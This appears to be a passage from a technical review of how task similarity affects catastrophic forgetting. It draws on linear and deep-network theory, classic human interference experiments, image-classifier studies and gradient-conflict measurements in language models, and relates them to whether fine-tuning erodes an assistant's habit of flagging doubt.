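If feature similarity is 0.9 and readout similarity is 0.1, forgetting is 1.32, which means the model ends up worse at the old task than if it had never learned it. If the two values are swapped, forgetting is only 0.008. In the first case, the new inputs strongly activate the old features, and the old weights turn these into large outputs that are wrong for the new task. Training corrects these outputs by changing those same weights. In the second case, the new inputs hardly involve the old weights, so the model can learn the new task using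 other weights.

When the readouts are identical, b is 1 and the formula becomes a²(1 − a)², which is the curve Goldfarb and colleagues found for models with a large surplus of weights, with a in place of 1 − x. Differentiating the formula shows that forgetting peaks at intermediate feature similarity only if b is above about 0.94, meaning the readouts must be nearly identical. At lower values of b, forgetting always increases with feature similarity.

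The intermediate-similarity peak therefore looks like a special case. It occurs only when two tasks have different inputs but answers that follow almost the same pattern. Shuffled-pixel benchmarks have this property by design, and Hiratani points out that they represent a relatively harmless kind of change.

He tested the predictions by training a small nonlinear network on digit images. He shuffled some of the pixels to change the features, and changed which outputs the digits mapped to in order to change the readouts. When the images stayed the same but the outputs were unrelated, the network ended up worse at the old task than before any training. It forgot little when the images changed completely and the outputs stayed the same. A peak appeared when the readouts were nearly identical, but it disappeared after long training.

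The model also shows how using different units for different tasks can reduce forgetting. Suppose each task activates a random fraction g of the inputs. The formula still holds, with the feature similarity a replaced by ga. For tasks with identical features and unrelated readouts, forgetting falls from 2 when all the inputs are active to 0.31 when half are. However, less of the old learning carries over when it would be useful.

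Penalising changes in the directions that matter for the old task works better still. In the linear model, this protects the old task almost completely at any readout similarity, unless the features are nearly identical. But this protection is deliberate, so we can infer little from it about what happens by default.

### Deep, wide networks

Theories of networks with one or two layers might not apply to deeper ones. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) presents a theory for networks with any number of hidden layers, each extremely wide. Most of the paper's results assume that the network fits each new task with the smallest possible change to its weights, which minimizes forgetting.

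With one readout for all tasks, forgetting increased with the similarity of the inputs and decreased with the similarity of the rules that connect inputs to answers. Neither relation peaked at intermediate similarity. If the rules differed at all, forgetting was greatest when the inputs were identical. This matches Hiratani's formula over most of its range. Adding layers made the representations of different tasks overlap less, and deeper networks forgot more slowly in long sequences of tasks.

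In the published version of the work, which has the same title, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) are more specific about which inputs matter. They give the example of an animal responding to mixtures of odours, only some of which determine the right response. A second task could share most of the odours but not the ones that matter. They built tasks from photographs. Some photographs in each task had the label +1 or −1, and the rest were distractors with the label 0. They varied how many photographs the tasks shared, how many of the shared ones had a meaningful label, and how many of those labels were reversed.

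The total overlap between the tasks' input features did not predict forgetting. What did predict it was a quantity that they call conflict. In a simplified form of the theory, which leaves the hidden layers at their random starting values and treats the two tasks as symmetrical:

forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures how much the two tasks' rules depend on shared features. Rule similarity measures how much the rules agree on those features. Conflict is high when the tasks rely on the same features in different ways, and low when they rely on different features or use the same features in the same way.

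A peak is still possible in both versions. According to the 2024 paper, changing the inputs usually changes the learned rules too, because a network can learn different rules from the same teacher if it sees different examples. A gradual change in the inputs can therefore reduce rule similarity first and relevant-feature similarity later, in which case conflict would rise and then fall.

They also studied networks with a separate readout for each task. If the second task has fewer examples than a hidden layer has units, the new readout can fit them without any change to the hidden layers, and the network forgets nothing. With somewhat more data, the hidden layers must change. The network can still remember the first task perfectly, but it fails on new examples of the second, despite fitting the training examples perfectly. With even more data, it learns the second task properly and begins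 to forget the first. The less similar the tasks are, the more data the network needs to reach this point. A network that forgets nothing after an update may therefore have learned very little that is useful.

### A result that points the other way

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, find a simpler relationship, in which less similar tasks lead to more forgetting. Their model trains on each example only once. They measure dissimilarity as the squared distance between the best weights for the two tasks, and forgetting as the increase in the squared distance between the model's weights and the old task's best weights. They derive upper limits on forgetting, and a greater distance between two tasks never lowers the limit.

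An exact expression gives the amount of forgetting, whereas an upper bound gives only a value that forgetting can't exceed. An upper bound can therefore keep rising even if forgetting rises and then falls. For example, x² is an upper bound on x²(1 − x)² for every x from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the bound has risen to 1, but x²(1 − x)² has fallen back to zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can't capture the peaks that others have found. They also have no lower bounds, which would show how close the upper bounds are to the actual forgetting.

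Their measure of forgetting makes it more likely that forgetting will rise steadily as tasks become less similar. It counts any movement away from one particular set of best weights as forgetting, even if the model still answers every old question correctly. This can happen in an overparameterised model, where many settings fit the old task equally well. One of their two bounds applies to losses that curve upwards in every direction, so each task has only one best setting. That is close to the linear model with no spare weights, where forgetting was also a distance between two solutions and grew steadily as the tasks became less similar.

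In their experiments, the researchers trained small networks on six tasks in a row, using either groups of ten classes from a standard set of photographs or digits with shuffled pixels. They kept the first task fixed and varied how much the sixth differed from it. They then measured the change in accuracy, averaged over the five earlier tasks.

| Difference between first and sixth task | Shuffled digits | Groups of photographs |
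|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.6 points | −22.4 points |
| 40% | −4.5 points | −23.7 points |
| 100% | −5.5 points | −26.5 points |

Accuracy fell further as the sixth task became less similar to the first, but the design makes this weak evidence against a peak. The network trained on four other tasks in between, so it could already have forgotten some of the first. A sixth task with the same classes or the same shuffle then gave it more practice on the first. The experiment therefore partly measures how well a similar task restores old learning, whereas the models with a peak describe how much a new task damages learning that is still intact. The averages also include the four tasks in the middle. For the digits, three levels of difference are too few to show whether there is a peak between 40% and 100%.

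The amount of training had a larger effect than similarity over the ranges tested. When the number of examples per task increased from 1,500 to 5,000, the average change on the shuffled digits went from +3.0 points to −15.6.

These models disagree mostly because they use "similarity" to mean different things. If two tasks need different answers, making their features more alike increases forgetting, while making the answers more alike reduces it. In shared-output models, forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity when the features change but the answers stay almost the same, and the model has many more weights than it needs. Without the extra weights, the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting.

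### From tasks to traits

In the assistant that flags doubt, the relevant features might represent that a question is hard to answer, and the readout would turn them into a phrase such as "I'm not certain". Later training does the most damage to a trait when it activates the same features but teaches responses unrelated to the trait, which can happen even if nobody is trying to remove it.

Training on code may cause fairly little forgetting of a conversational trait. A new collection of ordinary conversations could cause more, if its authors answered the same sorts of questions in a brisk style and never mentioned doubt. If, to use invented values, the conversations have a feature similarity of 0.9 with the situations where the trait appears and a readout similarity of 0.5, Hiratani's formula gives forgetting of 0.74. For code with a feature similarity of 0.3 and a readout similarity of zero,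 it gives 0.10. By this reasoning, another round of conversational training threatens a conversational trait more than training on a distant subject does.

The prompt might reduce the danger of forgetting if it leads a model to use partly different units when writing code and when talking to a user. This would lower the effective feature similarity between the two tasks, as in the version of Hiratani's model where only some inputs are active. How far language models separate their activities this way is an empirical question.

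None of these models includes pretraining. The student starts with zero or random weights, whereas a language model acquires most traits after pretraining has given it a large number of features. Pretraining could make a trait more likely to survive, if fine-tuning needs only small adjustments and other uses of the same features help to maintain them. It could also make a trait more vulnerable, because almost any two tasks will share some general features. Counting weights doesn't settle which regime applies either. A language model has far more weights than it needs to fit a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but the formula for this surplus comes from linear regression, and a large model trained with LoRA adjusts far fewer parameters.

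The models also leave out language. Their inputs are random numbers or small images, and each has one correct answer. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate a or b for a trait such as flagging doubt, where many responses are acceptable. A real dataset also mixes examples that support the trait with others that oppose it and many that do neither, and one correlation can't describe all three kinds.

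Long sequences of training have received the least attention. Goldfarb, Lee and Hiratani mainly analyse two tasks. Shan and colleagues go further and follow the first task while a network learns many others, although they assume that every pair of tasks is related in the same way. Forgetting then approaches a ceiling along a curve:

forgetting after t tasks ≈ F(1 − e^(−(t−1)/τ))

F is the ceiling on forgetting, and τ sets how many tasks it takes to get near it. If the tasks have similar relevant features and little conflict, forgetting rises quickly and levels off. If they have dissimilar features and equally little conflict, it builds up slowly over many more tasks. Suppose the first new task causes forgetting of 0.02 in both cases. If τ is 5, the ceiling is 0.11. If τ is 50, the ceiling is about 1, so the old learning eventually disappears. A test of the trait after a single update would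 give the same result in both cases.

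## Experiments on people and on small networks

Psychologists proposed in the 1920s, long before the equations that produce a peak, that moderately similar tasks do the most damage to human memory. They tested the idea on lists of words and then argued for decades about what "similar" meant. Experiments on small networks came much later. In a network, unlike in a person, researchers can return one part to its state before the new training and see whether the old learning comes back.

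### Word lists

Retroactive interference occurs when new learning impairs memory of older learning. For example, someone who knows Spanish and then studies Italian may find it harder to recall Spanish words. In proactive interference, older learning impairs memory of newer learning. *Interference Theory*, a handbook chapter, describes interference as the major cause of forgetting.

In 1925 and 1927, the psychologists Skaggs and Robinson proposed how retroactive interference depends on similarity. In the modern statement of their idea in Arnould's *Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis*, people remember a first task best when the second is identical or nearly so, worst when it is moderately similar, and somewhere in between when it is different.

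Early tests roughly supported the hypothesis, mainly the decline it predicted as tasks went from identical to moderately similar. Several used lists of letters or numbers and measured similarity by how many elements two lists shared.

John McGeoch and his colleagues got a different result with meaningful words. Simply Psychology's *Proactive & Retroactive Interference* describes an experiment that McGeoch and McDonald published in 1931. People learned a list of words until they could recall it perfectly. For the next ten minutes they either rested or learned something else, from numbers and nonsense syllables to synonyms of the words on the list. People recalled fewer words the more the new material resembled the list, and they recalled the fewest after learning synonyms. The results did not suggest that memory recovers as two tasks become nearly identical.

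McGeoch later suggested that even close synonyms might be only moderately similar, in which case his results covered just one side of the curve. Another psychologist, Charles Osgood, objected that nobody could prove the hypothesis wrong. It didn't define "moderately similar", so an experimenter could fit almost any result to some part of the curve. Experiments on networks have the same problem when they test only two or three levels of similarity.

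### Osgood's surface

In 1949, Osgood resolved a paradox about similarity and interference by separating the similarity of the stimuli from the similarity of the responses. Textbooks taught that greater similarity causes greater interference, yet people learn by repetition, in which successive lessons are as similar as possible.

In two experiments from the early 1940s that used the same materials, people learned to pair geometrical shapes with nonsense syllables, then learned a second list with new shapes. The second list improved memory for the first in Hamilton's experiment, which kept the same syllables, and harmed it in Gibson's, which used new ones. Both effects were larger when the new shapes looked more like the old ones, and close to zero when the shapes were unrelated.

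In 1946, Osgood tested how similarity between the old and new responses affects interference. People learned to pair letters such as "c.m." with a word such as "elated", and then learned a new word for the same letters. The new word always interfered with the old one, but less when their meanings were similar, as with "high" and "elated".

He combined these results into a surface whose height is the effect on learning or memory, with stimulus similarity along one axis and response similarity along the other. The table shows its general shape.

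| | Same response | Similar response | Unrelated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stimulus | Greatest improvement | Some interference | Strong interference |
| Similar stimulus | Improvement | Slight interference | Interference |
| Unrelated stimulus | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The top right corner corresponds to the most damaging combination in Hiratani's model, similar features with dissimilar readouts. The surface also explains how both earlier findings could be right. If the stimuli and responses of two lists start out unrelated and gradually become more alike together, the effect is zero at first, turns into growing interference, and becomes an improvement only when the responses are almost identical. This is roughly the curve that Skaggs and Robinson proposed, except that the worst point is close to the identical end. McGeoch's lists changed stimuli and responses together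 but stopped at synonyms, so on this account they never reached the range where memory recovers.

Osgood built the surface from existing results, so its agreement with them could not test it. He also guessed one part of it, that interference increases further when the new response is the opposite of the old one. Later evidence on response similarity is mixed. *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* lists experiments in which related material increased interference or led people to give words from the wrong list more often. In other recent experiments, similar responses reduced retroactive interference or even improved memory for the old pair. People also tend to remember a new pair better if they notice what has changed and can recall the change later.

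Experiments in which people first learned names for stimuli raised another problem for the surface. Learning to call a red light "cow" and a green light "horse", for instance, can make it easier to learn to move a control up for red and down for green. The stimuli are the same and the responses are unrelated, so the surface predicts harm. One explanation is that learning the names teaches people to tell the stimuli apart. Simply paying attention to the differences helped as much as learning names in about half of the experiments that compared the two. These experiments measured how well people learned the new task, not how well they remembered the old one, but Osgood meant his surface to cover both.

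His distinction between stimuli and responses has therefore lasted better than the exact shape of the surface, which other psychologists later tried to correct. The Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis has lasted mainly as a description of a pattern that can occur, without specifying when it does.

### When practice harms related memories

Remembering one thing can also make people forget something related, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. In a typical experiment, people study pairs such as METAL–iron, METAL–silver and TREE–birch. They then practise some of the words in some of the categories by completing prompts such as "METAL–ir__", and finally try to recall all the words.

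Leilani Goodmon and Michael Anderson reported the following rates of recall in 2011:

| Words | Recall at the final test |
|---|---|
| Practised, such as "iron" | 81% |
| Not practised, from a category that nobody practised, such as "birch" | 68% |
| Not practised, from the same category as a practised word, such as "silver" | 55% |

Practising "iron" left "silver" 13 percentage points below "birch", a clear case of practice harming related items more than unrelated ones. The comparison covers only two degrees of relatedness, so it doesn't test for a peak.

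Psychologists disagree about why practising "iron" makes "silver" harder to recall. Some think the mind suppresses "silver" because it competes with "iron" during practice. Others think "iron" interferes with recalling "silver" at the final test. Some experiments support the suppression account. When people studied the practised words again instead of retrieving them, their recall of the related words did not get worse. People can also forget related words after trying to complete a prompt that has no answer, even though there is then no practised word to interfere.

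The comparison with neural networks is loose. A language model's probabilities for the next word add up to 1, so training that makes one word more likely must make others less likely. But supervised fine-tuning is more like restudying a word, because both supply the answer, and restudying did not produce the effect in people.

### One task for people and networks

Results from word lists and from networks are hard to compare because the tasks differ so much. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same task. They tested 305 people online and, for each person, trained a small network on the same items in the same order.

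People learned where imaginary plants grow on a ring-shaped map of a planet. A fixed rule connected each plant's summer location to its winter location. For instance, the winter location might always be 120° clockwise from the summer one. People answered for summer, saw the correct location, and then answered for winter, so anyone who knew the rule could work out the winter answer. They learned six plants in task A and six new ones in task B, without warning that the task had changed. They then returned to the plants from task A, but no longer received feedback on their winter answers.

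The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions, in which the rule in task B was the same as in task A, differed by 30° (near), or differed by 180° (far). They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy when the new plants first appeared. They measured interference by estimating how much people used the new rule for the old plants at the end.

People in the near condition handled the switch better than people in the far condition, but afterwards they used the new rule more for old plants, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.31). The same differences appeared in the original sample and a replication. The networks showed a more extreme version of this pattern, applying the new rule to the old plants in the near condition and returning to the old rule without any interference in the far condition.

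The networks' hidden layers suggest why. After training on the near rule, a network represented both sets of plants in the same two-dimensional plane, whereas after training on the far rule it used two planes at right angles. The loss on the far rule also plateaued at first, much as it had on task A, while the loss on the near rule fell at once.

For these networks, a change of 180° makes the tasks unrelated, although it sounds like a contradiction of the old rule. A network outputs coordinates for both summer and winter. Moving every winter location to the opposite side of the ring reverses the sign of the winter coordinates and leaves the summer ones unchanged, so the agreement in summer cancels the disagreement in winter. In general, if two rules differ by an angle δ, the overlap between their sets of correct outputs is cos(δ/2), which is 0.97 for 30° and zero for 180°. The experiment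 therefore compared similar rules with unrelated ones and did not test contradictory rules.

The study also can't show what degree of similarity causes the most interference. When the rule stays the same, there is no new rule to adopt, so the researchers could compare interference only between the near and far conditions. The result fits a curve that rises and then falls, but they measured only two points on it, and the end where the rule stays the same is harmless by definition.

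The networks forgot old plants even though each plant was a separate input that had nothing in common with any other. Osgood's surface would give no effect for such unrelated stimuli, and Hiratani's formula would give zero forgetting because the features don't overlap. The forgetting occurred because the networks had two layers and all the plants shared the second one. Training on new plants changed how that layer turned summer locations into winter ones, which also changed the answers for the old plants. In the same way, an assistant could lose a habit through training on prompts that look nothing like the old ones, if its responses to both depend on the same internal rule.

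*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* found a related pattern in a network that learned two tasks with several dimensions. When the dimensions were unrelated, sharing a structure across tasks made no difference. When they were identical, a shared structure sped up learning. Interference appeared when the dimensions were similar but not identical, and the human data were consistent with this.

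### Why some people forgot and others didn't

The averages in the near condition combine two groups. After excluding people who never learned the new rule, Holton and colleagues found that 47.5% of the rest, whom they called "lumpers", applied it to the old plants. The others, whom they called "splitters", went back to the old rule.

Lumpers and splitters each did better on some measures. The lumpers adapted more easily to the new plants, and they did better on one plant for which they had never received winter feedback and so could get the answer only by using the rule. The splitters were better at remembering each plant's summer location, which couldn't be worked out from a rule, and at recalling whether they had first seen a plant in the first or second half of the experiment (90% correct, against 76%).

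Changing the size of the weights before training produced similar differences in networks. Networks with small initial weights build compact features that reflect the structure of the task (rich learning), while networks with large initial weights rely mostly on the random features they already have (lazy learning).

| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
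| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At the end, rich networks used the new rule for old plants every time, while lazy networks gave it a weight of only 0.20. Both kinds of network could learn both tasks, and the tasks were the same for each, so similarity alone can't predict forgetting even in this simple case. How the learner solved the first task also matters, and a test of that task alone might not reveal it.

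Holton and colleagues compared people with networks only by their behaviour and did not record brain activity. They point out that the size of a network's initial weights has no direct biological counterpart. The experiment lasted about 35 minutes, too short for slower processes that may protect human memories, such as consolidation during sleep.

### Animals and objects

Ramasesh and colleagues studied image classifiers that learned their own features from photographs. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with six classes of animal and four of vehicle. They worked with three common network designs, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

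The two results that seemed to conflict came from networks with different first tasks. A network that had learned only deer and dog forgot less if its next pair was also animals (cat and horse) than if it was vehicles (plane and car). But when a network had learned deer, dog, ship and truck together, training on cat and horse hurt the old animal classes more than the old vehicle classes. The results were consistent across different choices of classes, except that in the VGG network the truck class, like the animal classes, suffered more from later training on animals than from later training on vehicles.

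The researchers' explanation is that only the second network had learned to separate animals from vehicles. This fits the idea that forgetting peaks at moderate similarity. For the first network, both new tasks are fairly similar to the old one, and vehicles, the less similar of the two, are nearer the peak. Vehicles are beyond the peak for the second network because it treats them as very different from animals.

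If this is right, it should be possible to reduce forgetting without changing the second task. The researchers tried this by adding a third category, "other", to the first task and filling it with pictures from classes that appeared in neither task. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently from deer and dogs. When it then learned the second task, it could forget less of the first than an ordinary network did. The "other" pictures also gave the network more varied images to learn from, which may have improved its features in general, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of separation.

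A test in a simpler network comes closer to isolating the effect of feature overlap. The researchers froze the network's features after the first task, then rotated the features of the second-task pictures by a chosen amount to control how much they overlapped with the old ones. A large rotation greatly reduced forgetting, as the frozen-feature bound predicts.

To look for the peak itself, they made second tasks by blending. Each new training example was a weighted average of a picture from the first task and one from a dissimilar task, with the labels averaged in the same way:

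blended example = λ × (new example) + (1 − λ) × (old example)

The network had trained with the "other" category, so it could already distinguish animals from objects. At λ = 0 the second task repeats the first, and at λ = 1 it is entirely new. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values of λ.

This is direct evidence of a peak in networks that learn their own features, but blending is an artificial way to vary similarity. A blended picture looks like a double exposure, and its label is partly one class and partly another. Lowering λ makes the second task more similar to the first, but it also adds more old material, which gives the network practice on the first task. Real training data rarely changes this way. For example, a company that updates an assistant adds new documents and doesn't average them with old ones.

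Another experiment used a more natural change. A network learned to sort pictures into six broad categories, three of animals and three of objects. The researchers then replaced the species in two of the animal categories. Among the medium-sized mammals, for example, possums and raccoons replaced foxes and porcupines, and the small mammals changed in a similar way. The labels and the other four categories stayed the same. Of those four, the greatest damage was to the large carnivore category, which included bears and leopards and resembled the two categories that had changed. This is the closest of their experiments to an ordinary update of a deployed model, where the job stays the same and the examples shift.

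The experiments on names and lights suggest that something similar may happen in people, since practice at telling stimuli apart can reduce later confusion between them. The same new dataset could therefore damage a trait in one model and leave it intact in another, depending on what each model's earlier training taught it to tell apart.

### Where in the network the forgetting happened

Layers near the input of an image network usually detect simple patterns, and layers near the output combine them into features closer to the final classification. Ramasesh and colleagues ran several tests to find which layers caused the forgetting. In most of these tests, the network learned five CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, with separate outputs for each set.

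They first compared each layer's representations before and after the second task. The early layers had barely changed, while the later ones had changed a great deal. This doesn't prove that the later layers caused the forgetting, so the researchers also froze the earliest layers during the second task, which had little effect on how well the network learned it. In another test, they trained the network normally on both tasks, then restored some layers to their values from before the second task. Accuracy on the first task rose much more when they restored the last few layers than when they restored the same number of early ones.

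They also tested whether the network still contained the information it needed for the first task. They froze the network after the second task and trained a linear classifier to identify the old classes from its internal activity.

| | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the second task | 77.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| Accuracy after the second task | 59.2% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
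| New linear classifier on the network's activity | 75.9% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| The same kind of classifier on an untrained network | 42.0% | 54.3% | 44.7% |

The new classifier recovered nearly all the lost accuracy in two of the three networks and most of it in DenseNet. Results from untrained networks were poor, which shows that the recovered accuracy did not come from the classifier alone. The new classifier also relied more on early layers than a similar classifier did before the second task. Much of the forgetting was therefore suppression rather than erasure. When the researchers trained the full networks on the first task again, accuracy returned quickly, and in some cases ended up higher than if the network had never seen the second task.

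Some of the forgetting seems to come from the start of training on the new task. The outputs for the second task begin with random weights, so the first corrections to the rest of the network depend partly on those random values. When the researchers trained only the new outputs for up to five passes through the data before training everything else, the networks forgot less and performed about as well on the second task.

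Larger networks learned both tasks better but didn't forget noticeably less, even with about ten times as many weights. This seems to conflict with the theory that spare weights reduce forgetting. However, in Goldfarb and colleagues' formula, the benefit of spare weights depends on how similar the tasks are, and when half the dimensions rotate, adding weights beyond ten per dimension barely helps. The results could therefore fit the theory if these image tasks were moderately similar and even the smaller networks had plenty of spare weights.

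### Finding a route

The networks described so far all learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions and receives rewards. In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) found no statistically significant evidence that similarity alone affects forgetting in this setting.

The agent had to cross a map of connected junctions from west to east in as few steps as possible. It used Q-learning, storing an estimate of future reward for each action at each junction in a table rather than a neural network. After every move, the agent shifted its estimate for that move a tenth of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and 0.9 times the best estimate at the next junction.

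Graham ran a hundred trials with maps of three sizes, which differed in how complicated the shortcut through the middle was. Agents practised 2,500 times on an original map and then 2,500 times on an altered version. Each map had ten altered versions, with progressively larger changes. Graham measured forgetting as the change in the number of steps an agent needed on the original map after it practised on the altered one.

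The results ranged from almost no forgetting to differences of around 7,000 steps. On the two smaller map sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar pairs, fell to about half that level as the pairs became less similar, and then rose again. On the largest size, it was roughly the same at every level of similarity. Graham concludes from differences between the plots for the three sizes that the effect of similarity may depend on the complexity of the task. The thesis reports no statistical test of this interaction.

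The most similar pairs showed high forgetting, the opposite of what the peak predicts, but several features of the design make this weak evidence. The alterations covered only the first quarter of the possible range, and there were few pairs of maps at either end. The measure of similarity used distances and areas on the map, while the agent responded only to which junctions were connected. Forgetting was measured as an absolute difference, so an agent that improved on the original map counted as having forgotten. The agent also chose its moves partly at random, even during the test, so if it took 100 steps on one attempt and 140 on the next by chance, the measure would record 40 steps of forgetting.

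A lookup table also lacks the mechanism thought to produce the peak. It has no shared features for a new task to reuse and distort, so practice at one junction can affect another only through the estimates that connect them. The study therefore does not show whether similarity matters in reinforcement learning with neural networks, the kind developers use for language models.

### From small networks to language models

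These experiments can establish causes in a way that observing commercial models can't, because researchers chose how similar the tasks were, assigned people to conditions at random, and restored individual network layers to see what returned. But neither the amounts of forgetting nor the similarities at which it was worst carry over to language models. A 30° change in a rule about plants, or an equal blend of two photographs, has no counterpart on any scale that includes programming and conversation.

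As with the mathematical models, the lack of pretraining is probably the most important difference. Some of the networks had learned only two classes of picture before training on the second task began. A language model has already been trained on large amounts of both code and conversation, and distinguishing them helps it predict the next word. The experiments with animals and objects suggest that this should protect a conversational habit from training on code. The experiment with plants suggests that the protection is limited, because the networks lost the old rule even though none of the new plants resembled the old ones. An assistant might distinguish code from conversation well and still use one general rule for how confident to sound in both.

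It is also unclear whether fine-tuning a language model is more like rich or lazy learning. If fine-tuning mostly relies on existing features, it may cause little interference even between similar tasks. Holton and colleagues found that their main behavioural results held in both linear and simple nonlinear networks, but left the deeper networks of modern AI to future work.

The experiment with the linear classifier suggests a way to examine traits that have no single correct answer to score, such as flagging doubt. After training the assistant on code, researchers could check whether a simple classifier can still identify which questions the assistant can answer from its internal activity. If the classifier succeeds but the assistant no longer admits doubt, the assistant still has the information behind the habit, which would suggest that training suppressed the habit rather than erased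 it.

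## Language models: which skills and knowledge are lost

Because of pretraining, nearly any new task overlaps with something a language model already knows. Researchers measure the similarity of two real datasets, usually by comparing gradients, because they can't set it the way they set the angle between two inputs. They then look at which skills and facts the model loses.

### Conflict between gradients

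If the first-order rule holds for language models, a model should lose the answers whose gradients point against the gradient of the new data. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this one question at a time, using five models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights and four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (school and university subjects), MedQA (medical exams), ARC-C (school science) and CSQA (common sense). Each model answered over a thousand questions from each set, and the researchers then trained it on the ones it got wrong. Afterwards they counted how many of its originally correct answers had become wrong.

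For each question the model originally got right, they took the inner product of that question's gradient with the gradient of the new training data. Among the questions with a negative product, they called the third with products closest to zero "similar" and the third with the most negative products "dissimilar". These names are misleading because both groups conflict with the new data, just to different degrees. The table gives the percentage of each group that the model forgot, with the weak-conflict group before the slash and the strong-conflict group after it.

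| Model | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.4 / 48.9 | 20.6 / 62.8 | 1.0 / 23.2 | 3.7 / 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 / 37.9 | 0.0 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 56.4 | 0.0 / 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 / 36.0 | 1.2 / 46.0 | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 / 58.6 | 0.0 / 42.2 | 6.6 / 100 | 10.1 / 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 / 33.2 | 11.1 / 12.6 | 0.4 / 25.9 | 0.0 / 13.6 |

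Over all twenty combinations, the models forgot about 2% of the weakly conflicting questions and 36% of the strongly conflicting ones. Judging by the group sizes, more than 90% of the correct answers had a negative product, and so at least some conflict. The format of the questions may explain why conflict was so common. Every answer is a letter, so training that makes "B" more likely for one question can make "A" less likely for others. Similarly, pairs of digits interfered more in Kwapong's networks when they shared output units.

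The inner product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction. A question that the model only just got right has a long gradient, so its product can be large and negative even if its gradient doesn't point more directly against the new data. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore arise because a model easily loses answers it barely knew. Ranking the questions by cosine, which ignores length, would separate this effect from that of direction. The comparison also leaves out the middle third and the questions with positive products, so it can't show whether positive overlap protects an answer or whether forgetting peaks at some intermediate level.

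An intervention gives better evidence that conflict causes the forgetting. The researchers froze every weight for which the old and new gradients had opposite signs. The smallest Qwen model then learned 168 new MMLU questions, as many as with ordinary training, but forgot none of the old ones, compared with 188 under ordinary training. The method needs the old questions, but when the researchers used only some of them to decide which weights to freeze, it still prevented 59–82% of the forgetting on the others. Protecting some of a model's knowledge can therefore protect other knowledge, at least when both come from the same kind of test.

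Gradient conflict at the start of training doesn't determine how much a model forgets in total. With plain gradient descent, the smallest Qwen model learned 25% of the MMLU questions it had got wrong and forgot 21% of those it had got right. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, it learned 95% and forgot 23%. On the medical questions, Adam increased learning from 27% to 100% and reduced forgetting from 46% to 32%. The initial similarity was the same for both optimizers because the model and data were the same. LoRA made little difference. With it, the model learned as much as with full fine-tuning and forgot 20% on MMLU.

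Gradients from different tasks can also point in similar directions. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on ten algorithmic puzzles in turn, such as converting numbers between bases and measuring out water with jugs. The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients averaged 0.345 and was positive for 82% of pairs. Training on later puzzles raised accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The model also improved at the jug puzzle before training on it, and again afterwards while training on other puzzles.

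The mean cosine between these puzzles and six algebra tasks, such as integration and multiplying polynomials, was only −0.01. By the first-order rule, training in one domain should barely affect the other. Among the results here, this comes closest to measuring unrelated training, but Luo and colleagues measured forgetting only within each domain, so they did not test the prediction. A mean near zero can also result from averaging pairs of tasks that help each other with pairs that conflict. Even when gradients are perpendicular, curvature can still cause damage.

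Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.5 points across five task sequences, two with text and three with images. The image tasks are harder to reconcile with the rule, because the model used for them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, forgot more than the text model even though every measured pair of image-task gradients had a positive cosine.

| Sequence | Change in accuracy on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
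| Algorithmic puzzles | +1.6 points |
| Algebra | −1.1 points |
| Images: quantities | −7.2 points |
| Images: spatial reasoning | −1.5 points |
| Images: positions | −4.2 points |

This is weak evidence against the rule, because the image model learned so little that there was not much to forget. On the quantity tasks, for example, its accuracy went from 24.8% to 25.5% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The position tasks had only about 150 test questions, so a few changed answers could account for the drop. The researchers also measured the image gradients in separate runs that mixed in prompts from earlier tasks, not in the runs that produced these losses.

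### Losses in released models

Developers usually train on far more varied data than a set of puzzles or exam questions. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models before and after a stage of training, using 12 benchmarks that they grouped into nine kinds of knowledge and skill. They did not measure gradients. In the table, a base model has had only pretraining, and instruction tuning teaches it to follow users' requests.

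| Later training | What the model forgot | What else improved |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate amounts of most things, more in maths models | Little |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate amounts, most in culture and general knowledge | Mainly maths |
| Reasoning training on a base model | Little of most things, but a moderate amount of general knowledge and a lot of culture | Maths and logic, by a large amount |
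| A little reasoning training after instruction tuning | Little | Little |
| A lot of reasoning training after instruction tuning | Varied widely | Varied widely |

Reasoning training therefore improved the subjects most similar to it and caused the largest losses in culture, which seems very different from it. Models with few spare weights show a similar pattern, with the largest losses on the least similar tasks. But the released models compared here differ in many ways at once. Facts about culture may also be easy to lose for another reason, such as appearing rarely in pretraining. Much of the improvement in maths probably came from following the benchmark's instructions better, which would make a subject look similar to the training even if the model had learned nothing new about it.

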